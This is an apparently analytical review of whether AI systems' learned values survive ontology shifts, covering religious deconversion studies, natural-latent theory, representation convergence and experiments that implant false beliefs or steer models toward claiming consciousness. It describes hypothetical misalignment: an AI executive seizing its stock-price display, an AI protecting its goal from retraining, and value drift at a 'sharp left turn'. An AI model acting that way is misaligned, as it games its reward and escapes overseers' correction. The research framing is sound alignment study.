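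Leavers may have kept their benevolence even though it left no residue. Residue is the difference between leavers and people who were never religious, so a value that everyone shares leaves none, even if every leaver keeps it. To find out whether a value carried over, researchers have to compare the same people before and after they left religion.

In *Psychological changes during faith exit*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) tracked the values of 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left their faith within three years. The leavers' values changed in much the same way as those of people who stayed, except that stimulation, the value placed on excitement and novelty, rose more among leavers. This is probably the best human evidence that learned values survive a changed world model, although the study covers a short period and one religious group, and some of the leavers moved to another religion.

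It also suggests that people's values may start to change before they leave their religion. Jarrett (2018) reports in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* that the future leavers already placed less value on conformity, tradition and benevolence at the start, and more on self-direction, pleasure and power. Hui and colleagues think that beliefs and values might have begun to change long before people left. This would fit co-adaptation, in which values and world model shift together in small steps. But it would also fit people's values changing first and leading them to drop the beliefs that no longer suit them. If values change first, the middling scores of former believers in other studies could partly reflect which people leave.

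In *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, Chan, Lau and colleagues found that religiosity and values influence each other. They surveyed 3,248 Chinese adults and followed 695 of them for about three years. Being Christian predicted that people would come to value tradition more and self-direction, pleasure and security less. Among the Christians, valuing benevolence predicted that their faith would later deepen.

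Even where residue exists, it may not last. *Religious Identity and Morality* reports the same middle position for former believers on five kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, in samples of 312 and 957 people. The Conversation adds that the effect is strongest among former evangelicals and that leavers come to resemble the never religious over time. In *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion*, signs of residue seem to give way to a longer drift toward indifference to religion. Shard theory can explain this, since people who stop going to church also stop getting whatever reinforced those values. A sceptic could say that the values did break, only slowly. An experiment that tested an AI system's values just once, right after the shift, would miss such a decline.

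*Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) draws on eight samples from three countries, with 11,017 people in total. Leavers were more liberal than religious people and, in the pooled adult samples, also more liberal than people who had never been religious, rather than in between. Among 1,857 adolescents and young adults, leaving religion predicted a later shift toward liberal views. Political attitudes are not quite values, but these results fit neither camp's prediction well. The attitudes didn't carry over, but they didn't scatter either, since leavers on average became more liberal. A reaction against their former community would explain this better than a failure to translate old categories.

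In *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, 766 Spaniards played games in which they could share money with or trust a stranger. Two subgroups of non-religious people with different upbringings did not differ significantly in how they played, which the researchers took as evidence against the theory that parents pass their values on. But only 30% of the sample was non-religious, so the comparison involved about 230 people and could have missed a modest difference.

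People who leave a religion may not have fully changed their world model. *To Hell With the Devil*, a study of 925 people, found that former believers hold on to some negative religious beliefs. Someone who has left the church but still half believes in hell may behave well out of fear of it. This is a reason for experiments on AI to include a manipulation check, a separate test of whether the intervention changed the world model as intended.

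The evidence makes it unlikely that dropping something as important as God from an ontology throws a person's other values into disorder. But people don't deconvert at random, and deconversion also changes their friends, routines and sources of approval, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the new ontology from these other influences.

### When a concept must be available in the new model

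The natural-abstraction view needs no gradual change, and part of it has a mathematical form. Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that observes two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and explains them with a latent variable Λ, meaning something in its model that it doesn't observe directly. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once the agent knows Λ, one part tells it nothing more about the other.
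2. **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In practice, they only need to be small.

Temperature is a good example. When a gas in a container has settled down, measuring either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature, which is redundancy. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region don't help predict those in the other, which is mediation.

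Suppose that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Bob's latent can be anything that satisfies mediation. The theorem guarantees that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of Alice's. Because Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, it is information that the two parts share. Bob's latent must contain that information, or the parts would still be correlated once the value of his latent was known.

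Natural latents are also the only ones with this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, or all of X₂, since either choice trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. For an ontology shift, Alice can stand for an agent before the shift and Bob for the same agent afterwards.

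#### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because it can usually be inferred from either batch. If the second batch contains 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too, but if it contains 505, the chance is a little under 60%.

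Before looking at either batch, Carol has about 1 bit of uncertainty about the first majority. Looking at the second batch reduces this to 0.058 bits on average. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only when the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. The bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

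The theorem allows for such errors. Given the mediating latent, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

If an agent that valued mostly-heads coins moved to a world model that represented each coin's bias, the new model would still contain the information needed to identify those coins. Knowing only the majority would not reveal the bias, because "mostly heads" fits almost any bias above one half. Translation works in both directions only when both agents use natural latents. The theorem also doesn't cover a move from biases to majorities, because the majority alone doesn't explain why two batches of flips from the same coin contain similar numbers of heads.

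#### What a discovery does to the guarantee

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but a real discovery usually changes an agent's predictions. Most people would want to say that the concept of water stayed the same when chemists learned that water is H₂O. But someone who knows the formula expects different results from some experiments than someone who doesn't.

The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, since the agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Suppose that, for the diamond agent, X₁ and X₂ each describe the hardness and transparency of one half of a stone. The agent predicts the same things about these properties before and after it learns about isotopes. If "diamond" is a natural latent over them, the new world model still determines which stones are diamonds. If X₁ and X₂ also include the halves' weights, the predictions differ and the theorem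 no longer guarantees this. The theorem therefore gives good support in cases where a new model redescribes a kind. It doesn't settle what an agent should do when new observations split a kind, which is where the fragile-values camp expects most of the damage.

Another limitation is that Bob may be able to work out Alice's latent without having any concept that corresponds to it. If he stores all of X₁, he has the information about diamonds along with everything else. Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively, without a theorem, that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest latent that explains how the two parts are related.

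### Do neural networks arrive at the same concepts?

Whether learners converge is an empirical question. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Much of the evidence consists of similarity scores. For example, researchers might give photographs to a vision network and their captions to a language model, then check whether both networks represent the same pairs of items as similar. The scores rose as models became larger and more capable.

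*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges part of this result. It separates global measures, which compare the overall pattern of similarities across all the inputs, from local ones, which check whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. Without correction, a common global measure rose with model size, as Huh and colleagues had reported. After calibration to remove the effect of scale, the evidence for global convergence largely disappeared, while local agreement remained strong. The pattern was the same for networks trained on video. The paper instead proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models converge on which things are close to each other.

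A September 2026 reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argues that the earlier comparison mixed up two questions: how large a region to examine and what to compare within it. The researchers found convergence at both local and global scales when they compared only relations, such as which inputs connect to which, but much weaker convergence when they also required the distances to match. They tested only one kind of global structure, a skeleton of links joining all the inputs, so other kinds may behave differently.

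On either reading, two networks share the same pattern of which concepts are close to each other, but not the distances between them. That would be enough for a value to refer to the same thing in both. It might not preserve the value's weight, because the diamond concept could activate more weakly in one network than in the other even if both represent the same stones as similar.

Critics also suggest that networks may agree because the photographs, text and code used to train them all come from people, who chose what to record and built the instruments. Networks might converge on the world as people document it, and an agent that learned from quite different instruments might form different representations. Many vision networks develop edge detectors, but edges are close to the mathematically best way of encoding an image, so this is weak evidence that networks will agree on "tree" or "fairness".

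*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) makes a version of this argument precise. Suppose a model groups possible states of the world together and predicts the next word from the group alone. Its lowest achievable loss equals the unavoidable uncertainty plus a penalty, which is zero only if the training text never distinguishes between states in the same group. The simplest model with no penalty therefore makes exactly the distinctions its training text supports. In one test, using translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, the number of groups needed rose from one to five as the range of text widened.

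If this is right, networks agree partly because their training data draws the same distinctions. Two networks trained on texts that never mention isotopes will both represent carbon as a single kind, even though carbon has several isotopes. Dalla Riva also predicts that pressure toward simplicity will remove the distinctions that help least with prediction. An agent could easily lose the distinction between mined and laboratory-grown diamonds this way, even if it cares about the difference.

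Convergence between networks also doesn't guarantee that concepts stay stable within one. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they become more capable, which allows a weaker model's concepts to differ a good deal from those it will have later. If an agent acquired its values early, its concepts might change precisely because it was moving toward the ones that all capable learners share. The natural-abstraction view supports the survival of such an agent's values only if the concept it valued was already close to the final version.

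### A concept without the value

Even if the diamond agent's new world model contains a clear concept of diamond that any other learner would recognise, the agent may not want diamonds. A nurse and a torturer can have the same concept of pain, and a language model can describe human happiness in detail whether or not anything in it favours making people happy.

None of the evidence for shared concepts is about how those concepts affect decisions. Training may have tied the agent's decisions to something other than the concept of diamond, such as the appearance of a diamond on camera, which could also be a natural category. Or the decisions may still depend on the old representation rather than on the agent's good new concept of diamond.

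Pope is sceptical of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent can have more or less any goal. He says on AXRP that people arrived at it without understanding deep learning. But even if training can't produce every combination of intelligence and goals, it doesn't follow that an agent will value a thing because it understands it.

On the co-adaptation view, reward can attach a value to a new representation while the old one is still in use, but this takes time and continued training. If researchers replace a representation in a finished network all at once, the natural-abstraction view gives some reason to expect a usable concept of diamond afterwards, but neither view explains how the old value would become attached to it.

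## What each view predicts for editing, retraining and environment changes

On the mechanism-based view, a learned value is a computation that uses some of a network's representations but not others. Two values that produce the same behaviour can use different representations, so one can survive an ontology shift that disrupts the other.

### Two assistants and two lessons

Two hypothetical AI assistants protect people from harm. In one, training has tied this behaviour to a feature for "person", where a feature is a pattern of activation that stands for a concept. The other learned from a great deal of theology, and training tied the behaviour to a feature for "has a soul". Both features are active whenever either assistant deals with a human being, so they behave identically.

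Researchers then retrain both assistants on particle physics. This changes much of their world models, which now represent solid objects as excitations of quantum fields. But the assistants still recognise people by their faces, names and conversation, and physics textbooks don't discuss souls. Neither feature changes, so both values should survive. Next, the researchers retrain both assistants on texts written on the assumption that nothing has a soul. This changes much less of their world models, but the soul feature stops activating for human beings, so the second assistant's protective behaviour loses its input, while the first assistant protects people as before.

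The value can fail only if the feature itself changes. If the second assistant learns to deny that souls exist but its soul feature still activates around people, it will keep protecting them.

A value can also depend on more than one feature. Suppose the push to protect someone is 0.7 if the person feature is active, plus 0.3 if the soul feature is active. Losing the soul feature reduces the push from 1 to 0.7. The assistant still protects people when the competing push is 0.5, but not when it is 0.8, so a test with only easy choices would not detect the change.

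Several writers have made similar arguments about particular cases, but none makes a general forecast. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who loves a friend and then learns how cells and atoms implement the friend's mind. Ruthenis expects the love to stay the same unless that person also had preferences about cells and atoms. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes values as entangled with the concepts in an AI's world model and gives an example close to the soul case, remarking that it seems bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Ngo was making a point about which values are simple to represent, not about what a network would do after losing the concept.

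A contributor to an online discussion of ontological crises argued that people's core values are feelings, such as feeling loved or safe, which the brain computes from patterns that begin as simply as a caregiver's smile. The contributor reasoned that this computation has to be fairly isolated from the rest of a person's knowledge, because otherwise people could convince themselves that they were loved while everyone was planning to kill them. Most ontology shifts would therefore never affect those values. The exception is someone who examines their own mind closely enough to challenge the assumptions behind those feelings, which the contributor thought could become unpleasant for a while.

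*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the related example that evolution linked reward to taste buds because this was easier than linking it to a complex concept like nutrition. The page uses the example to argue that training produces a mess of motives only loosely connected to its target, which is a fragile-values argument. But a craving triggered by taste should also be hard to remove by changing someone's beliefs, since a student can finish a degree in nutrition and still want cake.

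The mechanism-based view, like Ruthenis's claim about terminal values, predicts an outcome only if researchers identify the value before they cause the shift. They could find out which features the value depends on by suppressing one feature at a time and seeing which choices change.

### The predictions side by side

Most of the arguments on all sides concern agents in general and rarely include predictions for a particular kind of experiment. In the table, a dagger (†) marks a prediction that someone has published, at least in general terms. The other entries are inferences from each view's premises, and its supporters might not accept all of them.

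The effect sizes are inferences too. A small effect is no bigger than the usual difference between two training runs with the same set-up. A large effect changes most of the choices that the value used to govern, and a moderate effect falls in between.

| Kind of shift | Fragile-values expectation | Co-adaptation view | Natural-abstraction view | Mechanism-based view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | The value weakens or changes referent. Large effect if the edit splits or drops the valued kind, small if it only redescribes it. Models with the same training fail in different ways. | The value weakens at first. Moderate to large effect, because the edit is sudden. The value recovers with further rewarded training, and an edit made in small steps does less harm. | Small effect if the valued category is natural, large if it isn't. Pace makes little difference. | Anything from no effect to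 a large one, depending on whether the edit alters what the value reads. Restoring that representation alone restores the value. |
| Retraining | The value weakens or changes referent, with more risk in a larger shift.† Moderate to large effect. Some runs keep the value and others lose it, and retraining on the old material doesn't reliably bring it back. | The value carries over if the shift comes in small steps.† Small effect when slow, moderate when fast. Continued reward helps. | The new model still determines the old concept if it was natural.† Small effect on values tied to such concepts, large on others. Separate runs agree on the referent. | Small effect if training leaves the value's inputs alone, large if it overwrites them. Values in early layers are more likely to last.† |
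| Environment change | The value looks intact until the agent faces situations unlike its training, then fails.† Small effect at first, large later. | The value spreads to the new categories as the agent learns them. Small effect if reward is still shaping the agent, moderate if its weights are frozen. | Small effect for natural categories, even after an abrupt change. Large for categories that held only in the old environment. | Small effect if the valued thing still activates the old inputs, large if it doesn't. With frozen weights and a cleared memory, the old choices return with the old environment. |

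### Editing

Suppose researchers edit the diamond agent, replacing its single representation of carbon with a separate one for each isotope. On the co-adaptation view, this is the worst way to introduce the change, because the old and new representations never coexist.

Immediately after the edit, the co-adaptation and fragile-values views predict much the same result. They differ over what happens once the agent is again rewarded for approaching diamonds. If values and world models adjust to each other, the diamond value should recover. The fragile-values view predicts a less consistent result, with one copy of the agent perhaps coming to value shiny stones and another carbon-12. The same rewards would also give a diamond value to a network that had never had one, so researchers would need to train such a network for comparison. The edited agent has recovered its diamond value only if it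 learns it faster than the other network does.

If the network hasn't trained since the edit, reversing the edit exactly restores the original weights, so the value returns whichever view is right. After a long period of further training, the views make different predictions. If the value has adjusted to the new representation, it should be disrupted again when the old one returns, then recover. The fragile-values camp can cite de Blanc's corridor as a precedent for a worse result, since the middle square usually failed to survive a round trip between the two models.

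How far the damage spreads depends partly on how a network stores its values. Pope describes an extreme case, a three-layer network that gets reward for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. Each layer handles one of these tasks, and reward changes only the layer responsible. The layers would then have different values, so an edit to one layer might damage only one value. Pope adds that real networks are nowhere near this specialised. An edit aimed at one concept will therefore probably disturb several values a little, and researchers who test only the target value would miss the other changes.

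The natural-abstraction prediction comes from a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell that compares two finished models, so it applies equally whether one turned into the other over a year or in a second. The theorem also implies that an edit that truly removed the diamond concept should make the network worse at predicting one half of a diamond from the other. If the network predicts as well as before, it still contains the information in some form. Predicting a small effect requires the further assumption that the learned value will connect to the information in that form.

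### Retraining

For retraining, the views differ most on how much pace matters. Armstrong's scale on AXRP, from a repainted car to an extreme ontology change, measures the size of a shift, not its speed. A fragile-values researcher could therefore expect slow retraining to end as badly as fast retraining if both produce the same world model. On the co-adaptation view, slow retraining should do much less harm.

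In the comments on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (Ruthenis, 2022), one commenter argued that slow drift in values is normal and that sudden change is the danger. The comment alluded to a parable in which Gandhi takes a series of pills, each of which makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. Another commenter replied that this would be a tragedy at any speed. A value that changes smoothly can still end up far from where it began, so researchers need to compare each version of a model with the original, because comparing it only with the previous version could miss the change.

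Ngo gives two reasons, besides the small steps of gradient descent, to expect values to change slowly in retraining. Developers can lower the learning rate, and the training signal may not easily reach a network's early layers. Values stored in those layers may therefore be more likely to survive. This is the most specific mechanism-based prediction published. Ngo also warns against measuring the change by how far the weights have moved, because a network could keep most of its goals while changing which it pursues for their own sake and which as a means to others. Ngo would rather measure which circuits caused a given output.

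The co-adaptation view depends on path dependence, the tendency of what a network learns early to influence what it learns later. A comment under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* called this the most important assumption in Turner's story. The story requires that, once the agent has learned to want diamonds, later training builds on that value instead of strengthening every motive that would have earned the same reward. The commenter doubted that this happens in very large networks. As networks grow, each update becomes smaller, and training may come to resemble an ideal reasoner that gives weight to all the plausible hypotheses at once. Larger networks usually train on more data, though, which might restore path dependence. Turner was not persuaded by the further complaint that the story was too good to be true, because some people seem to keep their values in this way. If the commenter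 is right, co-adaptation protects values less as models get bigger, and a reassuring result from a small network would be weak evidence about a large one.

The views also disagree about whether to keep rewarding the agent while its world model changes. On the co-adaptation view, continued reward maintains a value. But in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that continued reward tends to fit an agent's motives too closely to the reward function, including its errors. He is discussing a future kind of AI that learns somewhat as the brain does. The diamond agent might come to want whatever the sensor in the training room registers as a diamond, and no test that used the same sensor would reveal the problem.

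### Environment changes

If researchers give the diamond agent stones that differ only in weight and let it discover isotopes, it uses the old and new categories at the same time and has evidence connecting them that an edit would not provide. One commenter guessed that a sufficiently smart and reflective AI might notice how its old ontology corresponds to its new one and attach its values accordingly.

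People did something like this when the aeroplane made them decide whether owning land included the right to forbid flights overhead. Societies settled the matter by asking what they wanted from ownership, and it helped that a ban would have been nearly impossible to enforce before radar. This fits what the robust-values camp expects, but it took deliberation, which a small network can't do.

The fragile-values camp worries more about what an agent can do in its new environment. One writer imagined an AI chief executive that learns from the company's stock price. While the AI is weak, it can raise the price only by running the company well. Once it is powerful enough to take over the price display, it does that instead. If tested in the original environment, it would have seemed a good executive. Ngo suggests that an AI might not reorganise its values until it meets situations unlike its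 training, much as a politician might promise to govern well but think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI capabilities generalise much better than values. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) asks whether an AI's motivation to be obedient would survive as the AI keeps changing its ontology, ideas and options. Byrnes argued in 2025 that the sharp left turn had not happened yet. Anyone who agrees can treat a model's stability under a single change as weak evidence about the effect of repeated changes.

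An environment change can also narrow a value without any visible sign, which Ngo calls value concretization. Ngo imagines an AI that has learned to acquire resources and then trains in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources, and if it is simpler, the broader value may disappear. The difference shows only when other resources return and the AI ignores them. Researchers could therefore detect the narrowing by reversing the environment change, so reversal is much more useful here than after an edit.

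If the agent's weights are frozen, it can still revise its picture of the world in its working memory, but training can no longer adjust its values. Every view then predicts that restoring the old environment and clearing the memory will restore the old behaviour. Most of the co-adaptation view's reasons for optimism no longer apply, and whether the value survives depends on what it already took as input.

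### How the robust-values camp divides

The co-adaptation and natural-abstraction views both predict that a diamond value should survive a slow shift. Only co-adaptation gives a reason to expect a value for stones found on Tuesdays to survive one too, and only natural abstraction predicts that the diamond value would survive an overnight change. An experiment that varied only the pace or only the category could therefore support one view over the other. Neither view's proponents have described the disagreement this way, but it follows from their premises.

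Ruthenis holds the robust-values view but disagrees with Pope about training. In the 2022 essay, Ruthenis argues that an AI which understands its own training well enough to steer it will protect its goal and work out how the goal applies in new ontologies. Until then, training can change the goal along with everything else, and Ruthenis thinks people would be worse off if that remained true up to superintelligence. This suggests that retraining is the most dangerous of the three interventions and that letting a capable agent revise its own world model is the safest. On the co-adaptation view, by contrast, training keeps the value attached. Ruthenis's main evidence was that human values had survived the growth of civilisation, a claim that Ruthenis later held less strongly. One commenter objected that people count only the values that survived, such as love and laughter, as human values,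 and forget that people once burned cats for entertainment.

John Wentworth also thinks that minds tend to share concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that the main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, is over natural abstraction, and gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being right about it. But Wentworth doesn't expect current training methods to reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose, and cites this as the reason for being much less optimistic than researchers such as Pope. Someone with Wentworth's views could predict that an agent's concept of diamond will survive almost anything and still doubt that the agent ever valued diamonds.

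Yudkowsky's reply implies that how much a concept shifts depends on its subject. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an advanced AI, but expects larger differences in concepts about actions and the largest in concepts that depend on the AI's own internals. "Easy to understand" belongs to this last group, because what is easy depends on who is doing the understanding. Yudkowsky puts human values in the same group. Wentworth agrees that many of them belong there, since people want to feel happy and to have some control over their own futures, whereas a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe hardly needs a concept of itself. If this is right, experiments on diamonds will make learned values look more robust than experiments on kindness or honesty would.

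Intuition isn't a reliable guide to which concepts are natural. A reader asked for examples of concepts that don't depend on the thinker's internals, and someone suggested "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". Another reader objected that whether two people count as married can depend on how much weight the person judging gives to law and to religion.

The conditions in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem offer a better test. In their example of redundancy, a few small patches of a photograph each reveal the colour of a bicycle. A serial number stamped on the frame appears in only one patch, so it fails the redundancy condition. The natural-abstraction view therefore gives more reason to expect that a value for red bicycles will survive a shift than that a value for bicycles with even serial numbers will. Researchers could rank the two values this way before changing the network.

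## Experiments that edit facts or internal representations

All the predictions for editing assume that an edit changes the world model, which is hard to achieve. A language model edited to say that cakes should be baked at 450°F may have changed its model of how baking works, or it may only have learned to repeat that statement. In the second case, a value that depends on how baking works has no change to adjust to.

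### How deep an edit goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured this difference, which they call belief depth. They took 24 false facts and, in their main experiments, implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight language model. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Nothing the model had learned contradicted these.
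- Conceivable but false events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law.

Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. Without them, the consequences would be unclear. For example, it would be unclear whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse-cube law.

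Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions and kept the most effective. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters a model's weights so that it associates a subject with a new object, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. They split each description into single-sentence claims to suit AlphaEdit. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated news articles, textbooks and other documents that presupposed the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In the table of predictions, AlphaEdit belongs in the editing row and synthetic document finetuning in the retraining row.

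They then tested whether the models used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. A model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F should write different code for a smart oven and set a different maintenance budget for a bakery. Prompted and finetuned models did use the implanted facts, except for some of the egregious ones. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief, and giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help.

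To challenge the beliefs, the researchers next told models that their recent training had included something false, asked them to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against them for four turns. Prompted beliefs tended to collapse, while finetuned ones mostly held, again with exceptions among the egregious facts. Some of the models tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, spent up to 1,200 tokens thinking critically about an implanted fact, it reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

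Finally, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by finetuning. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to detect the false ones. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed the finetuned claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the probes may have relied on those words.

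Finetuning's success depended heavily on plausibility, with the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but egregious facts benefited from more. For one of them, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

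The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, and implanted beliefs about gravity also affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find exoplanets. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to critique a text stating the law, it could identify the law as false. The network seems to have kept both accounts of gravity and used one or the other depending on the task. This resembles Pope's picture of a learner with many ontologies. It also means that a researcher can't check the belief in one kind of task and the value in another, because the model might use the new account only in the first.

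Direct questions are a particularly poor manipulation check. Training models on a wider variety of documents barely changed their answers to direct questions, but it made them use the fact much more in other reasoning.

None of the four examples is an ontology shift. A golfer's career decision is a new fact that uses existing concepts, and even an inverse-cube law of gravity still uses the concepts of mass, distance and force. Splitting carbon into isotopes or removing souls from a world model would require many connected changes, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test larger systems of belief. Such changes might well count as egregious for a model, in which case the shifts that matter most for the dispute would also be the hardest to implant.

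### What survival shows after a shallow edit

Slocum and colleagues measured beliefs, not values, so their results don't confirm or refute any prediction in the table. But they do affect how to read the editing and retraining rows. If an edit leaves most of the world model as it was, every view predicts that the agent's values will stay the same, so their survival wouldn't show whether values are robust.

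A value's survival is weaker evidence of robustness when the edit may have been shallow. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one view divided by its probability under another, shows how much weaker. Suppose a value has a 90% chance of surviving a deep edit under the robust-values view and a 20% chance under the fragile-values view. If the edit is certainly deep and the value survives, the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 in favour of robustness. Now suppose the value has a 95% chance of surviving a shallow edit under both views, and the edit has only a 30% chance of being deep. The probability of survival is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.935 under the robust-values view and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.725 under the fragile-values view, so the ratio falls to about 1.3. If the edit is certainly shallow, the ratio is exactly 1 and survival favours neither view.

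Finetuning can cause the opposite mistake. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes brought up the implanted fact in barely related conversations. A model that brings up diamonds too readily might choose differently among jewels even if its values haven't changed. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced the problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. A researcher could also train a comparison model on the same number of documents about something unrelated to the value.

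### Steering models toward claiming consciousness

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, intervened on how models represent which things have minds, which is closer to an ontology. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. They used the versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions, all small models by current standards.

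To find the direction, Kim and colleagues used 3,096 prompts with responses that either affirmed or denied that the model was conscious. The examples came from a project that finetuned models to claim consciousness. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "consciousness vector" v. While the model was answering, they added cv to the activations at one layer, where c sets the strength. They chose settings that raised the model's rating of its own consciousness and related traits by 2 to 7 points out of 10 and kept its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, within 4 points of normal. This choice guaranteed a rise in those self-ratings but not changes in other answers.

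The models rated various things from 0 to 10 on how much they have intentions, emotions, free will and so on. The table gives averages over the three models, along with the answers of 500 people in the United States.

| What the questions were about | Unsteered | Steered | People's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Mountains, wind and other natural things | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
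| Cars, televisions and other technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Human beings | 7.00 | 7.11 | not asked |

Spiritual belief rose too. On 13 questions about the supernatural, scored from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.20 to 2.11, with the largest increases for vampires, witches and werewolves. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale.

Kim and colleagues also gave the models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the models' answers were from people's. Steering reduced the divergence by 0.83 on average (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.96). The reduction was largest, at 1.42 (1.02 to 1.83), for a group of questions labelled "values".

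As controls, they tested whether steering damaged other abilities. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 4.3 points on a test of reasoning about other people's thoughts, but neither drop was statistically significant. On HI-ToM, a harder test of the same kind, accuracy fell by 6.8 points from a baseline of 40.5%. That drop was significant, which fits poorly with their conclusion that social reasoning was unimpaired. They don't report steering the models in a random direction of the same size, so it is hard to know how much any disturbance that strong would have changed the answers.

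### Did the moral answers follow the minds?

The steered models may have attributed minds to all kinds of things, and their moral views changed to match, or steering may have changed how they answered questions in general.

The ratings in the table favour the second explanation somewhat. Steered models rated everything around 7 on average, so a television scored nearly as high as a human being. A network that had merged people, animals and objects into one kind might do this, but so might one biased toward answering 7. In Gemma-2-9B, ratings for technology rose from 0.01 to 6.02, while ratings for human beings fell from 7.72 to 6.84. A pull toward one part of the scale would explain why people were rated lower, which a belief in widespread minds would not.

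Questions with the same format but a different subject could help show whether steering changes ratings in general. If a steered model also rated mountains 7 out of 10 for edibility, its ratings for consciousness would mean little. Kim and colleagues wrote questions about physical properties, such as a robot's durability, but used them to study how instruction training had changed Llama's internal directions, not to check the steered models' answers.

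The "values" group has only five questions. Four are about making sacrifices for "the one I love", and the fifth is about a relative marrying someone of another religion. None of them seems to depend on whether cows or oceans have minds. On the mechanism-based view, a value that uses the concept of a loved one as input should not have changed. Questions about eating meat or experimenting on animals would have been a much better test.

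Another problem is that Kim and colleagues' measure of closeness to people's answers heavily penalises confidence. Suppose people split evenly between two answers and a model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%. The divergence is about 1.61. If steering makes the model less sure, and it gives 80% and 20%, the divergence falls by 1.39 to about 0.22. That reduction is almost as large as the one for the values questions, though the model still prefers the same answer. Kim and colleagues also invited models in the prompt to choose a neutral option if they had reservations, so a model that hedged less could look more human for that reason alone.

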